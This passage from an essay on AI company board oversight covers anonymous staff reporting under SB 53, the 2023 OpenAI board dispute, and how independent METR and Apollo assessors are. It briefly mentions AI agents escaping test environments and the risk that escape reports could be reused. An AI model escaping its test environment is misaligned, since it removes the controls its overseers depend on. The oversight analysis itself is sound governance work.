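People who have just left can speak more freely, if their contracts allow it. In 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the policy. A board should confirm that no exit agreement prevents a former employee from talking to directors, and a director should interview departing senior safety staff in person. Some of these people will be angry or mistaken, so the interviews are most useful for finding out which records to request.

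Some employees will speak only if nobody can identify them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on the most serious safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused in the report.

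The law already gives directors one source of evidence that management did not prepare, but it has gaps. It covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who sees a skipped test may not be covered. Quarterly reporting is also slow when agents are escaping from a test environment. The board can open the reporting channel to all staff and contractors, and have urgent reports sent to a director the same day.

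#### The screenshots of 2023

OpenAI's directors learned a great deal informally in 2023. According to Helen Toner's account in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman and did not think he would change. They supported this with screenshots and other documents that no management paper would have contained.

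The evidence arrived late because the executives had not felt able to speak earlier. Toner says they later tried to play down what they had told the board, which left the directors defending a decision based partly on those statements. OpenAI's reply to her relied on the findings of the WilmerHale review. With a formal channel, the directors would have had dated statements and an investigation in which Altman could respond. That might have produced a stronger case against him or an innocent explanation.

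### What each source can test

| Source | Claims it can test well | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Whether management can answer hard questions about a release | Problems that never appear in its papers |
| Embedded assessor | Whether a model is ready and its monitors work | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the policy, and what the company has contracted to pay | Weak evaluations, unless the team includes a specialist |
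| Auditor under the Accord | Whether the company meets the new minimum standards, once they exist | Dangers that the standards leave out |
| Staff | Whether anybody doubted a claim, and when safety lost to a commercial goal | Problems that nobody inside has noticed |

None of these sources reveals much about competitors. For that claim the board still needs its own forecaster and customer data.

### Objections to using these sources

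Assessors depend on the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

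Assessors have nevertheless published unwelcome findings. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report, and Apollo complained about OpenAI's terms less than three weeks after announcing the pilot. These criticisms are evidence of independence, but they don't show what an assessor would do with a finding so damaging that it could end the relationship.

Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then made directors on the audit committee, rather than executives, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. An AI company's board could voluntarily hire its own assessors in the same way, for a fixed term that management cannot cut short.

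That would not make assessors fully independent, because the board could still drop them and only a few organisations can do the work. Assessors also have connections beyond management. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Only a regulator with its own right of access could do the work without the company's permission.

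#### Secrets and authority

Executives have good reasons to worry about leaks. For example, a report on how an agent escaped from its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. A board can limit the risk by having directors read sensitive reports on a secure device, without keeping copies. Internal auditors can handle the most sensitive material, and assessors can publish a shorter version.

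But some directors have conflicts of their own. Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC members OpenAI announced in 2024, runs Quora, which sells access to chatbots from several AI developers. A detailed account of an unreleased model could be commercially valuable to such a company, so the board may have to withhold some reports from the directors who know the industry best.

Private channels can also undermine executives. If employees take every lost argument to the board, managers can't manage, and a director who gives orders to a safety team makes it unclear who is in charge. To limit these problems, executives should know that the channels exist, directors should use them to ask questions and never to give instructions, and anyone accused should be able to reply before the board acts. Some executives will still become more guarded with a board that talks to their staff. That drawback is easier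 to justify for releases and serious incidents than for ordinary business.

#### Too much to read

A member of a safety committee can find time to read reports from assessors and internal audit, even though part-time directors already receive more paper than they can absorb. If four assessors each write two 80-page reports a year and internal audit writes four of 30 pages, the total is 760 pages, or about 25 hours of reading a year at two minutes a page.

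Following up on findings takes much longer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions about development. The committee needs a single list of open findings, each with an owner and a deadline, and should discuss the overdue ones before it considers the next release. A small staff could maintain this list and check that management has fixed each fault.

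Staff who summarise reports for busy directors decide what the directors see, and they may work with management every day. Assessors should therefore write their own one-page summaries, and each year the committee should choose one full report at random and compare it with its summary.
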